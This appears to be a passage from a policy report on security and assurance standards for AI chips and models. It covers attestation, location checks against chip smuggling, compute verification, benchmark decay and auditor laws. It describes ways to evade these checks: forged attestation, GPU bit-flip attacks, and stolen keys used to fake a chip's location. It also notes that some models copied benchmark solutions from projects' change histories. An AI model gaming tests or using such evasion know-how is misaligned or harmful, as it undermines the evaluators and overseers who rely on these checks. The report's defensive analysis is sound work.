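Attestation can't replace these inspections. Some accelerators combine several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that a central root of trust has limited visibility of the other chiplets, so it may not detect a malicious one.

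Some suppliers can ship a machine with its start-up process locked until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the maker know. Ruiloba Portilla describes this method, which makes the machine harder to alter in transit but doesn't reveal changes made before the maker locked it.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

Silent data corruption happens when a processor or accelerator makes an arithmetic error without reporting a fault. Guo and Tomlinson attribute it to defective chips that pass factory tests. Error correction in memory doesn't catch these errors, because the chip stores the wrong answer with check bits that match it.

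When a model suddenly gives bad answers, its operator may not know whether a chip is faulty or someone has flipped a bit. For a finished model, the operator can first hash the weights in memory and compare the result with a stored hash. If the hashes differ, the weights have changed, and the operator should treat the change as a possible attack. If they match, the operator can repeat the calculation on another chip, then test the suspect chip with calculations whose answers are known. A chip that keeps making mistakes with no other program running is probably defective.

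Rare errors take a lot of testing to find. If a defective circuit produces one error in every 10 million operations on average, testers need to run about 30 million operations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tests should also cover the chip's normal range of temperatures and voltages, since a defect may appear only in some conditions.

Attackers can benefit if operators mistake an attack for a fault. The A6000 flags itself for replacement after nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, and GPUThor caused that many within 18 hours. An operator who swapped the card could lose the evidence and let the attacker start on the new one. A standard should require operators to save the error log and a list of running programs before they replace a card. They should also save the log regularly, because the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

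### What owners can repair

Owners can reduce the risk from most of these weaknesses, but often can't remove the cause from chips they have already bought.

| Weakness | What owners can do now | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic memory encryption | Guard servers and accept reports only from listed processors | Encryption that changes with every write |
| Bit flips in graphics memory | Switch on error correction and stop sharing GPUs | Memory that detects and counters hammering |
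| A stolen attestation secret | Stop accepting reports from that chip | A chip with a new, better-protected secret |
| An arithmetic defect | Screen chips and repeat important calculations | A replacement chip |

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, which alters a processor's built-in instructions. Its earlier SGX design for consumer processors varied the encryption with every write, but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version dropped this defence in order to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that gives additional protection against Battering RAM's method, but Intel doesn't present it as a remedy for WireTap or TEE.fail.

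For graphics memory, Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and circuits that count how often a program activates each row. Both would use extra memory, time or chip area, and nobody has yet measured the full overhead on GPUs. A standard for future chips should set the required resistance to bit flips and let the maker choose the method.

### Certification and yearly chip generations

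Certification can take a year or more, while leading makers release new accelerators about once a year. If an evaluation took 18 months and started on launch day, the certificate would arrive six months after the chip's successor went on sale. A buyer who insisted on certification would always be a generation behind, and might be less secure as a result. GPUThor, for example, worked on every card it tested from one older family, but not on the newer cards.

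Certificates also apply to particular firmware versions, so when a maker fixes a serious flaw, its customers may have to choose between installing the fix and staying on a certified version. The standard should let them install the fix immediately and set a deadline for the laboratory to check it.

Slow evaluation is still worthwhile for hardware because a flaw in finished circuits may stay there for the chip's whole life. It is best used on a small part that the maker can reuse, such as the root of trust. If the same design serves four yearly generations, an 18-month evaluation that starts early is tolerable. However, one missed flaw would then affect all four generations. A new accelerator could also connect a sound root of trust badly, so the laboratory should test the connections again in each generation.

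For the rest of the accelerator, a standard could require shorter tests before every launch, including measuring leakage, running known Rowhammer patterns and placing an interposer on any exposed memory bus. Researchers have already published many of the methods, so a laboratory wouldn't have to invent them. The laboratory would need sample chips several months before launch, which the maker can provide if it knows early enough which tests the standard will require.

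## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

Attestation lets a chip's owner check which firmware the chip is running. Governments want similar evidence about chips they don't own, including which country a chip is in, who is using it and what it is computing.

The immediate concern is smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the usual way round the rules, in which a buyer claims that the chips are for a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then reships them to China. GeoComply sells location technology and stands to gain from location checks, but American prosecutors also allege large-scale smuggling. In March 2026 they charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term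 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts allegations that the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

The same evidence could one day support treaties. If several countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the others were keeping to the limit.

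### What American law may soon require

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required exported chips to have built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. This version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a physical or electronic security mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location.

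*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to release and pass the final text, and the Commerce Department might settle for inspections, so a drafter can't assume that American law will require location features in chips.

Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out a weakness in that option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The committee's text specifies only "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could prepare. A standard could require audits on random dates with at most a day's notice. It could also require a fresh attestation report from a sample of running chips, which a non-working replica couldn't produce.

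Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to deliver specific, randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them. If a buyer had secretly resold 200 of its 2,000 chips, requesting 29 chips would give about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. The chips need no new features, but the embassy or trade office needs secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

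### Timing a reply

A location check by reply time needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known position. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

> greatest distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km a second, so the safe limit is 1,500 km. Delays in the network or the chip can only make the chip seem farther away, so a smuggler can't use them to make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore.

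Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that fast private fibre could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can happen if the verifier estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Suppose detours and equipment usually slow signals to an effective 100,000 km a second. The verifier would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is 500 km away, but a chip on a direct private line could be 1,000 km away. A standard should therefore require verifiers to calculate distance using the speed of light in a vacuum.

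The result's usefulness depends on how far the server is from the places it needs to rule out. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds rules Hainan out. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Every millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 150 km to the distance limit, and a chip that took two milliseconds could never pass the Hanoi test. The standard can cap the signing time. It can also let the chip first return a short code, computed quickly from a secret it shares with the server, and sign the record afterwards.

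Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers 20 miles of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy requires a server very close to the chip. It is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish reliably between neighbouring data centres.

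### What a location standard has to fix

Servers have to be close to the borders that matter. If the nearest server is 1,200 km from a data centre, even a reply with no extra delay only narrows the chip's location to a circle 2,400 km across. An attacker who takes over a server can also fake reply times, so the standard should require that at least two servers run by different operators agree. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware, which is little for a large chip maker.

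A smuggler with a stolen signing key can defeat the check by putting the key on a small computer in Singapore, which answers on time while the real chip runs in China. Researchers have extracted such keys from server processors, so the standard should require hardware protection for the key, a way to revoke it, and an alarm when one identity replies from two places. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognising a chip by a physical fingerprint instead, which in principle would leave no stored key to steal. It cites earlier work that identified GPUs by their characteristic errors.

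Sending more probes reduces false alarms against honest owners. Suppose congestion delays four out of five replies beyond the limit. With 20 independent probes, a chip that is where its owner says it is would fail them all about 1.2% of the time, which means more than 1,100 false alarms in a fleet of 100,000. With 50 probes, only one or two chips would fail. Extra probes don't help a smuggler, because a reply from Beijing can't reach Singapore in time however many probes are sent. The verifier should use the fastest reply and spread the probes over several hours, since congestion usually delays many consecutive replies.

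Missing replies are harder to deal with, because a smuggler can leave the chip disconnected. Chips that haven't been smuggled also stop replying when they break or their owners switch them off. A study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. In a fleet of 10,000, that rate would explain about 45 unresponsive chips a year, but not 300. A standard could give the owner a week to explain each missing reply, then require a video inspection, and require an in-person inspection if the explanation fails. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply, so their owners should have to register them and name a date for switching them on.

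The most secure data centres need a separate rule. The draft SL5 Standard requires a network with no outside connection, so chips on it can't respond to a distant server. Inspectors could place a landmark server inside the building and collect its records on each visit.

### What chip makers offer now

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put reply-time tracking two to four years away. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald listed it among methods that could be working in about a year. They report a rudimentary but successful prototype on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and say NVIDIA is developing its own version, which times signals to servers it runs.

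NVIDIA's current product is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. The service was optional when NVIDIA first described it, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this might limit its value against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. According to NVIDIA, it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify a chip's identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no starting date, list of chips or penalty for refusing.

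According to NVIDIA's introduction to Fleet Intelligence, the service relies on an open-source, read-only program that customers install on each server and that sends data on power, temperature, faults and use to NVIDIA's cloud. Attested checks of each GPU's firmware and settings run daily, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On older Hopper chips, which include the H100, an owner who controls the server could presumably feed the program false data. NVIDIA doesn't explain there how the service works out a location, so an assessor would need that information before accepting its results as evidence.

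Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without anyone moving them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). To check compliance, auditors have to compare a data centre's customer records and bills with its capacity.

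### Verifying what the chips are computing

Checking compliance with a limit on training runs would require evidence about the computation itself. The table compares the main proposals. The last column is a rough guide to how much private data each would reveal, because that depends on its design.

| Method | Maturity | Accuracy | Private data revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage logs | Parts exist in current chips, hard problems unsolved | High, if nobody has broken the chip's security | Little, if logs hold only hashes |
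| Repeating part of the work | Research, with known attacks | Depends on the share repeated | Weights, code and data, on a trusted cluster |
| Network monitoring | Proposal, partly possible on existing hardware | Depends on how much traffic the monitor keeps | Potentially everything the chips exchange |
| Power and heat sensors | Proposal | Large violations only | How busy the chips are |
| FlexHEG | Proposal for new hardware | High, if nobody can tamper with it | Little, if checks stay inside the device |

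A chip can produce a signed usage log by hashing the model, code and data it works on and signing the record. An outsider can then check that a finished model came from the declared training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes on-chip methods like this as the most transparent, but lists unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the parties may not trust as drawbacks. Insecure chips might need replacing.

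An accurate log can still hide a violation. If a treaty limited the size of each training run, a developer could split a run ten times the limit into ten pieces and log each one truthfully. The standard therefore has to require developers to log the hash of the weights at the start and end of each run, so that a verifier can see when one run continues another.

A verifier can rely less on the developer's chips by rerunning part of the training on trusted ones. The verifier picks checkpoints at random, reruns the segment of training that follows each one, and checks whether it leads to the next checkpoint. Suppose a run has 5,000 segments and the developer has falsified 150. Rerunning 100 segments, or 2% of the computation, would catch the developer about 95% of the time, provided that a rerun always exposes a false segment.

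That condition is hard to meet because chips differ slightly in how they round and order their calculations, so even an honest rerun may not match exactly. The verifier therefore has to allow a margin, and a cheat can try to stay within it. Ruiloba Portilla lists other weaknesses, including artificial data and malicious code that can make a false record look genuine. The method also can't detect work on undeclared chips. The biggest drawback for an honest developer is that the verifier's cluster has to hold the weights, so both sides would have to guard the cluster together.

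In network monitoring, a device that both sides have inspected copies traffic between chips or servers and compares it with the declared work. A single link carrying 400 gigabits a second produces about 4.3 petabytes a day, and a large cluster has thousands of links, so the device can keep only samples or hashes. Encryption between chips protects the weights from theft but also hides the traffic from the monitor, so a standard that requires both encrypted links and network monitoring must specify who holds the keys.

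Sensors that measure power or heat reveal far less. If they can estimate a site's total computation only to within 10%, an operator with 50,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Such sensors could help enforce a rule against very large secret training runs, but they can't verify which model a developer trained.

None of these methods is ready to serve as a pass-or-fail test of a whole training run. Among commercial services, Fleet Intelligence's records of chip use come closest to a usage log, but its signed evidence covers firmware and settings, not the workloads the chips ran. Until a method is ready, a standard can require developers to keep hashed logs and checkpoints from which a verifier could later rerun segments of the training.

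### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A location check only supplies information, and people decide what to do with it. Other proposals would have the hardware enforce rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. This processor would check the accelerator's work against rules that the parties had agreed and could update, and would block anything that broke them. It might, for example, stop a training run that exceeded a certain size.

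*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the chip to follow the rules anywhere. If the device existed, adding a location check would probably take less than a year. But it would have to resist tampering by a state that had it in its own laboratory for years, and makers of current AI chips don't claim their products can do that.

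Mistakes are also more serious when a chip can refuse to work. If each of 100,000 chips wrongly refused to work once in ten years, the operator would have about 27 stoppages a day, and each could interrupt a training run that used the whole cluster. False location alarms at the same rate would lead to about 27 enquiries a day.

Many objections to built-in controls are about remote disabling. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied there were any. The following month its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. This is a strong argument against a shutdown command, since one stolen key might stop a country's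 data centres at once. It is a weaker argument against a location reply, because an attacker who stole the key used for those replies could lie about a chip's position but couldn't switch the chip off.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also questioned whether tracking works, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America reports. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment. NVIDIA is now requiring its own location tool, so the objection is hard to sustain for country-level checks on new chips, though it is still fair for older ones.

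Foreign customers may fear surveillance and buy Chinese chips instead. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill in the U.S. Congress, replies that location checks protect privacy and would let Washington approve more exports without losing track of the chips. The bill also mentions larger shipments to partner countries. But buyers have no guarantee that looser export rules will follow, and a service that sends usage data to an American company collects much more than a location. A standard can reduce the fear of surveillance by limiting the chip's reply to its identity, the random number and the signature, and by letting the customer's own government run some of the servers.

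The standard should cover reporting and restricting functions in separate documents, so that a buyer can accept one without the other. A maker that claims its chip only reports should have to let a laboratory check the circuits and firmware for commands that let the reporting component stop the computing cores.

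## Setting thresholds, choosing assessors and keeping a standard current

A location check has an obvious pass mark, because a chip is either in a permitted country or outside it. Most of the other properties vary by degree, so a drafter has to decide how much is enough, as well as who measures it and how long the result stays valid.

### Four ways to set a pass mark

An absolute limit is a fixed figure, such as the 83 misses allowed in the baggage example, and buyers can easily compare products against it. It works best where the measurement is undisputed and the figure has a clear justification, as with the limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave.

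A comparative limit requires the product to do at least as well as a reference system, such as the previous release. It is useful when nobody can justify an absolute figure. The standard should require both systems to be tested on the same inputs, which makes a real difference easier to detect. Suppose the old baggage model misses 80 of 2,000 prohibited articles and the new one misses 95. If the models were tested on different images, the gap of 15 could easily be luck. If they were tested on the same images, the tester can compare just the articles that only one model missed. If the new model alone missed 20 and the old model alone missed 5, the gap is three times its standard error (15 / √25), so the new model is almost certainly worse. The standard should also keep the reference fixed. If each release may be one point worse than the one before, performance could fall ten points in ten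 releases.

The drafter can also work backwards from the harm that people would tolerate. Suppose the operator of the email assistant that makes payments expects 2,000 attack campaigns a year and would accept one success. The limit is then a success rate of 0.05% per campaign. Testers would need about 6,000 campaigns without a success to support that figure, or up to 12,000 working days at two days each, so testing alone can't show that the assistant meets the limit. If the bank's own checks stopped 95% of fraudulent payments, the assistant's limit could be 1%, which testers could support with about 300 campaigns without a success.

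The last option is mandatory disclosure with no pass mark. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, works largely this way. Large developers choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must publish those thresholds and may not make materially false statements about following their own rules. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

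Disclosure suits a property whose measurement is still disputed, such as interpretability, because a pass mark would make one contested method mandatory. But a developer can publish a lax threshold and meet it. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, observes that standards without thresholds last longer, but that complying with them doesn't show that a risk is acceptable. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise from banking, where the Financial Stability Board lets the most important banks choose the size of one buffer against bankruptcy within a set range. An AI standard could likewise let developers choose a threshold within a range once researchers roughly agree on a sensible limit.

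### How tests decay

Any public test loses value once developers can train or tune their systems on it, and any test may contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, had both problems. In each task, a model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove flawed ones.

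In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for fixes to additional bugs. That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it was about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

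GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall details of certain tasks or their original solutions, and Gemini reproduced one from its identification number alone. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it after the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. On that estimate, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, because sound tasks could contribute at most 70. Lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes may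 explain some of those points, and copying may explain more. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A standard that had named SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's advice would soon have needed a correction, but international standards bodies typically revise their texts only every five years. A standard should therefore set rules for building and checking test items, and leave the items themselves to a maintainer who can replace them at any time. The maintainer should have experts check a random sample that includes both items that models pass and items they fail. The standard can also set the share of faulty items, perhaps 5%, at which the maintainer must withdraw the test.

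### Keeping the test data secret

In July, NIST (2026) launched a testbed that keeps its data away from developers. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party. It will publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, but NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. Participation is voluntary, and NIST compares models without passing or failing them, so a standard that used the testbed would need its own threshold.

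Even a test on secret data becomes less reliable if developers may retake it. In the baggage test, a model with a true detection rate of exactly 95% passes about 4% of the time. If a developer submitted ten such models, each tested on a fresh sample, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one would pass. If the same sample were reused, the developer could also learn from each score which changes suited that sample. A standard should limit the number of attempts and require the report to list them all.

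Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, since outsiders can't examine the test items. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tasks because they were public. The maintainer of a secret test should have independent experts check the items under a confidentiality agreement, and should publish items when it retires them.

Testing a proprietary model normally means that either the developer sees the test questions or the evaluator gets the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's attempt to avoid both. The company and its partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, are testing a small Gemini model inside a confidential-computing environment that hides the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

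The pilot runs on Google's own cloud, however, so Google runs the service that is meant to hide the questions from it. Researchers have forged attestation reports on similar technology by attaching cheap equipment to a server they controlled. An evaluator with very sensitive questions, such as a government testing for weapons knowledge, might prefer servers that a third party guards.

### When to test again

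A certificate should list the events that end or suspend it.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | A short fixed set every time, and the full test after a large change |
| New tool connection | Every route from untrusted text to the new tool |
| Newly published attack | The attack and variations on it, within a set number of days |
| New chip, driver or number format | Known counterexamples, attestation and leakage |
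| Faults found in the test itself | The affected items, after correction |
| Expiry date | Everything |

Repeating every test after every change would be unaffordable. The email assistant's test consists of 60 campaigns of up to two working days each, so a company that released a new version every week would need up to 24 full-time testers. Adding one tool requires much less retesting. If the agent has three sources of untrusted text and five tools, the assessor has already examined 15 routes, and a sixth tool adds only three more.

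It is hard to decide what counts as a large change. Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but lets the developer decide which models qualify. A standard can be more precise by requiring a full test whenever results on the short set differ by more than a stated margin from those of the last fully tested release. If developers could compare with the previous release instead, a series of small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a full test. Narayanan and colleagues recommend matching retesting to the level of risk, so the margin could be wider for a film recommender than for a medical device.

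### Developer, laboratory or government

Developers know their systems best and can test them daily, but they gain from a good result. An outside laboratory is more independent, though it may be lenient to keep a customer. Government testers don't depend on the developer's fees and may know of secret attack methods, but there are few of them. A sensible division is to accept the developer's own declaration where errors do little harm, require an outside laboratory where errors could injure people, and reserve government testers for claims about resisting attacks by states.

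An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory has suitable staff, methods and equipment and is free of conflicts of interest. Of the main international standards, ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify AI management systems. A drafter should name the standard that fits the assessment, because a firm accredited to review a company's procedures may be unable to attack a model. Skilled assessors are also scarce. NTIA cites a comment from GovAI, a research organisation, that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models.

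Two accredited laboratories may still disagree. Repeatability is how closely one laboratory's results match when it repeats a test, and reproducibility is how closely results from different laboratories match. If s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, and s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' long-run averages, a single result from a random laboratory has a standard deviation of

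> s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

and two laboratories' results will differ by less than about 2.8 × s_R in 95% of comparisons. With invented values of 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points, s_R is 0.85 and the difference can reach 2.4 points. One laboratory could measure a model's accuracy at 96% and another at 94%, on opposite sides of a 95% pass mark. More repetitions would barely help, because most of the variation is between laboratories. The accreditation body should instead send the same reference model to every laboratory and track down the cause of any disagreement, such as different image software.

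A laboratory can also check its set-up by reproducing a known result. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS, an AI safety organisation, first reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4, and documented its hardware because computing infrastructure can affect the results. Matching scores show that the set-up is right but not that the test is sound, since both organisations would have run the same broken tasks.

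### What new laws ask of auditors

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year.

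The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report the methods used, the people involved, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is modest for companies of this size.

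The audit covers compliance with the Act, which mostly concerns the developer's own published safety framework. A clean report therefore means that the company did what it promised, but those promises could be weak. The developer also chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions don't require it to change auditors after a few years, as a stricter standard might.

California's law regulates auditors. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company if they have an interest that could impair their independence. An earlier version would have banned them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Registration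 shouldn't be treated as accreditation, because the summary mentions no examination of auditors' competence.

A companion law, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the minimum legal requirements. To judge this consistently, they will need standards that specify what counts as exceeding the minimum.

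### Where the four properties conflict

Interpretability researchers need to read a model's weights and activations, but security rules limit who can access them. A strict limit on outbound data also makes it impractical to send them to researchers outside the enclave. A model with 100 layers of 8,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, produces 1.6 megabytes of activations for every token. At a limit of 120 kbit/s, the activations for a 1,000-token conversation would take about 30 hours to transfer.

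The draft SL5 Standard would have this work done inside the weight enclave, so that only the findings have to leave. But the enclave runs only tested and signed code, and interpretability researchers constantly change theirs. If each approval took a day, trying 20 versions of a tool would take about a month. Researchers could save time by developing the tool on a less sensitive model and submitting only the finished version for approval. A method that works on one model may still fail on another, so the schedule should allow for several rounds in the enclave.

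Outside auditors face the same conflict. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on site. These precautions against theft are reasonable, but an auditor who can't keep evidence can't defend the findings later. A standard could have the developer store the evidence in a sealed archive on site and give the auditor a hash of the archive, so that the auditor can later check whether it has been altered. The standard should also require the audit report to list every restriction that prevented a test.

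Logs help an assessor reconstruct an incident, but they also expose users' text if they are stolen. A service that logs a million requests a day, at 3,000 characters each, accumulates about 5.5 terabytes of text in five years. If it deleted the full text after 90 days, it would hold only 270 gigabytes at a time. The operator could still keep times, software versions and hashes for the full five years, along with the complete records of any incident. However, an attack discovered after four months would be harder to investigate, so the retention period should be longer than the longest time the operator expects an attack to go undetected.

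Different committees often write the standards for different properties, so each committee may assume that its own requirement comes first. A security standard should specify how authorised auditors get access, and an audit standard should refer to that procedure instead of requiring unrestricted access.

### Standardising early or late

The main argument for waiting is that an early standard may lock in a weak method. For instance, defences that adaptive attacks later broke would have met a standard based on attack success on a fixed list of jailbreaks. Early rules may also favour established companies. A $1 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million a year, but at most 0.2% for a company covered by the Illinois Act. According to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised the cost of audits and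 the immaturity of the field in a letter about California's registry.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This is weak evidence that large companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford, because the Act exempts smaller companies from the audits. Industry influence over the text of standards is a more serious concern. NTIA reports that industry dominates standards work, and found that buying the standards mentioned in its consultation would cost over $1,700, which might matter to a small charity but not to a large developer.

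Waiting to set standards also causes problems. NTIA argues that missing standards leave companies unsure how to comply, make audits less useful and give the public less assurance. The gap can last for years. Speakers at the workshops behind Narayanan and colleagues' report said a new workplace safety rule in the United States can take 10 to 12 years. On that timetable, a rule begun in 2026 would arrive between 2036 and 2038, long after the models it was written for had gone out of use.

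Other industries show how to start using standards before every question is settled. The cybersecurity case in the same report favours small, regular updates as threats change. LEED, a standard for sustainable buildings, spread widely in North America by setting measurable targets, from water use to bicycle parking. American workplace safety officials pause enforcement while they help companies comply, and a similar approach would reduce the burden on small AI companies. Perhaps the closest precedent is NIST's testing of commercial facial recognition products, which began in 2002. The published results showed differences in accuracy by race and gender.

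Drafters have good reason to standardise test methods and reporting formats early, because they can easily correct them if the standard has a short expiry date. They have less reason to set pass marks early, because companies design products and sign contracts around them. A drafter could publish the method first, collect results for two years, and set the pass mark once laboratories can reproduce each other's measurements.

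### Global bodies and small groups of states

How quickly standards can be set and revised also depends on how many countries have to agree. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that like-minded democracies set safety thresholds, because they have similar values and can revise the thresholds quickly. It suggests that the United States and China discuss incident response plans, since a shared baseline could build trust. The global committee, ISO/IEC's SC 42, has the most legitimacy but is slow and has less technical expertise, so the paper recommends that it work on vocabulary, interfaces and shared methods for interpretability.

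Interpretability is an odd choice for the slowest group. The same paper cites a 2024 NIST plan that lists interpretability among the topics needing more basic science before standardisation. A global committee could usefully agree on terms and a format for reporting results, but faithfulness tests change too fast for a standard it might revise every five years.

The same reasoning applies to the other properties. Attestation formats suit a global body, because a verifier in one country has to read attestations from another country's chips. Methods for testing robustness also suit a global body, though each region can set its own pass marks. Standards for protection against state spies belong with a small group or a single country, since the states that would do the spying also have seats on the global committees. NTIA accepts that national security may sometimes require national standards.
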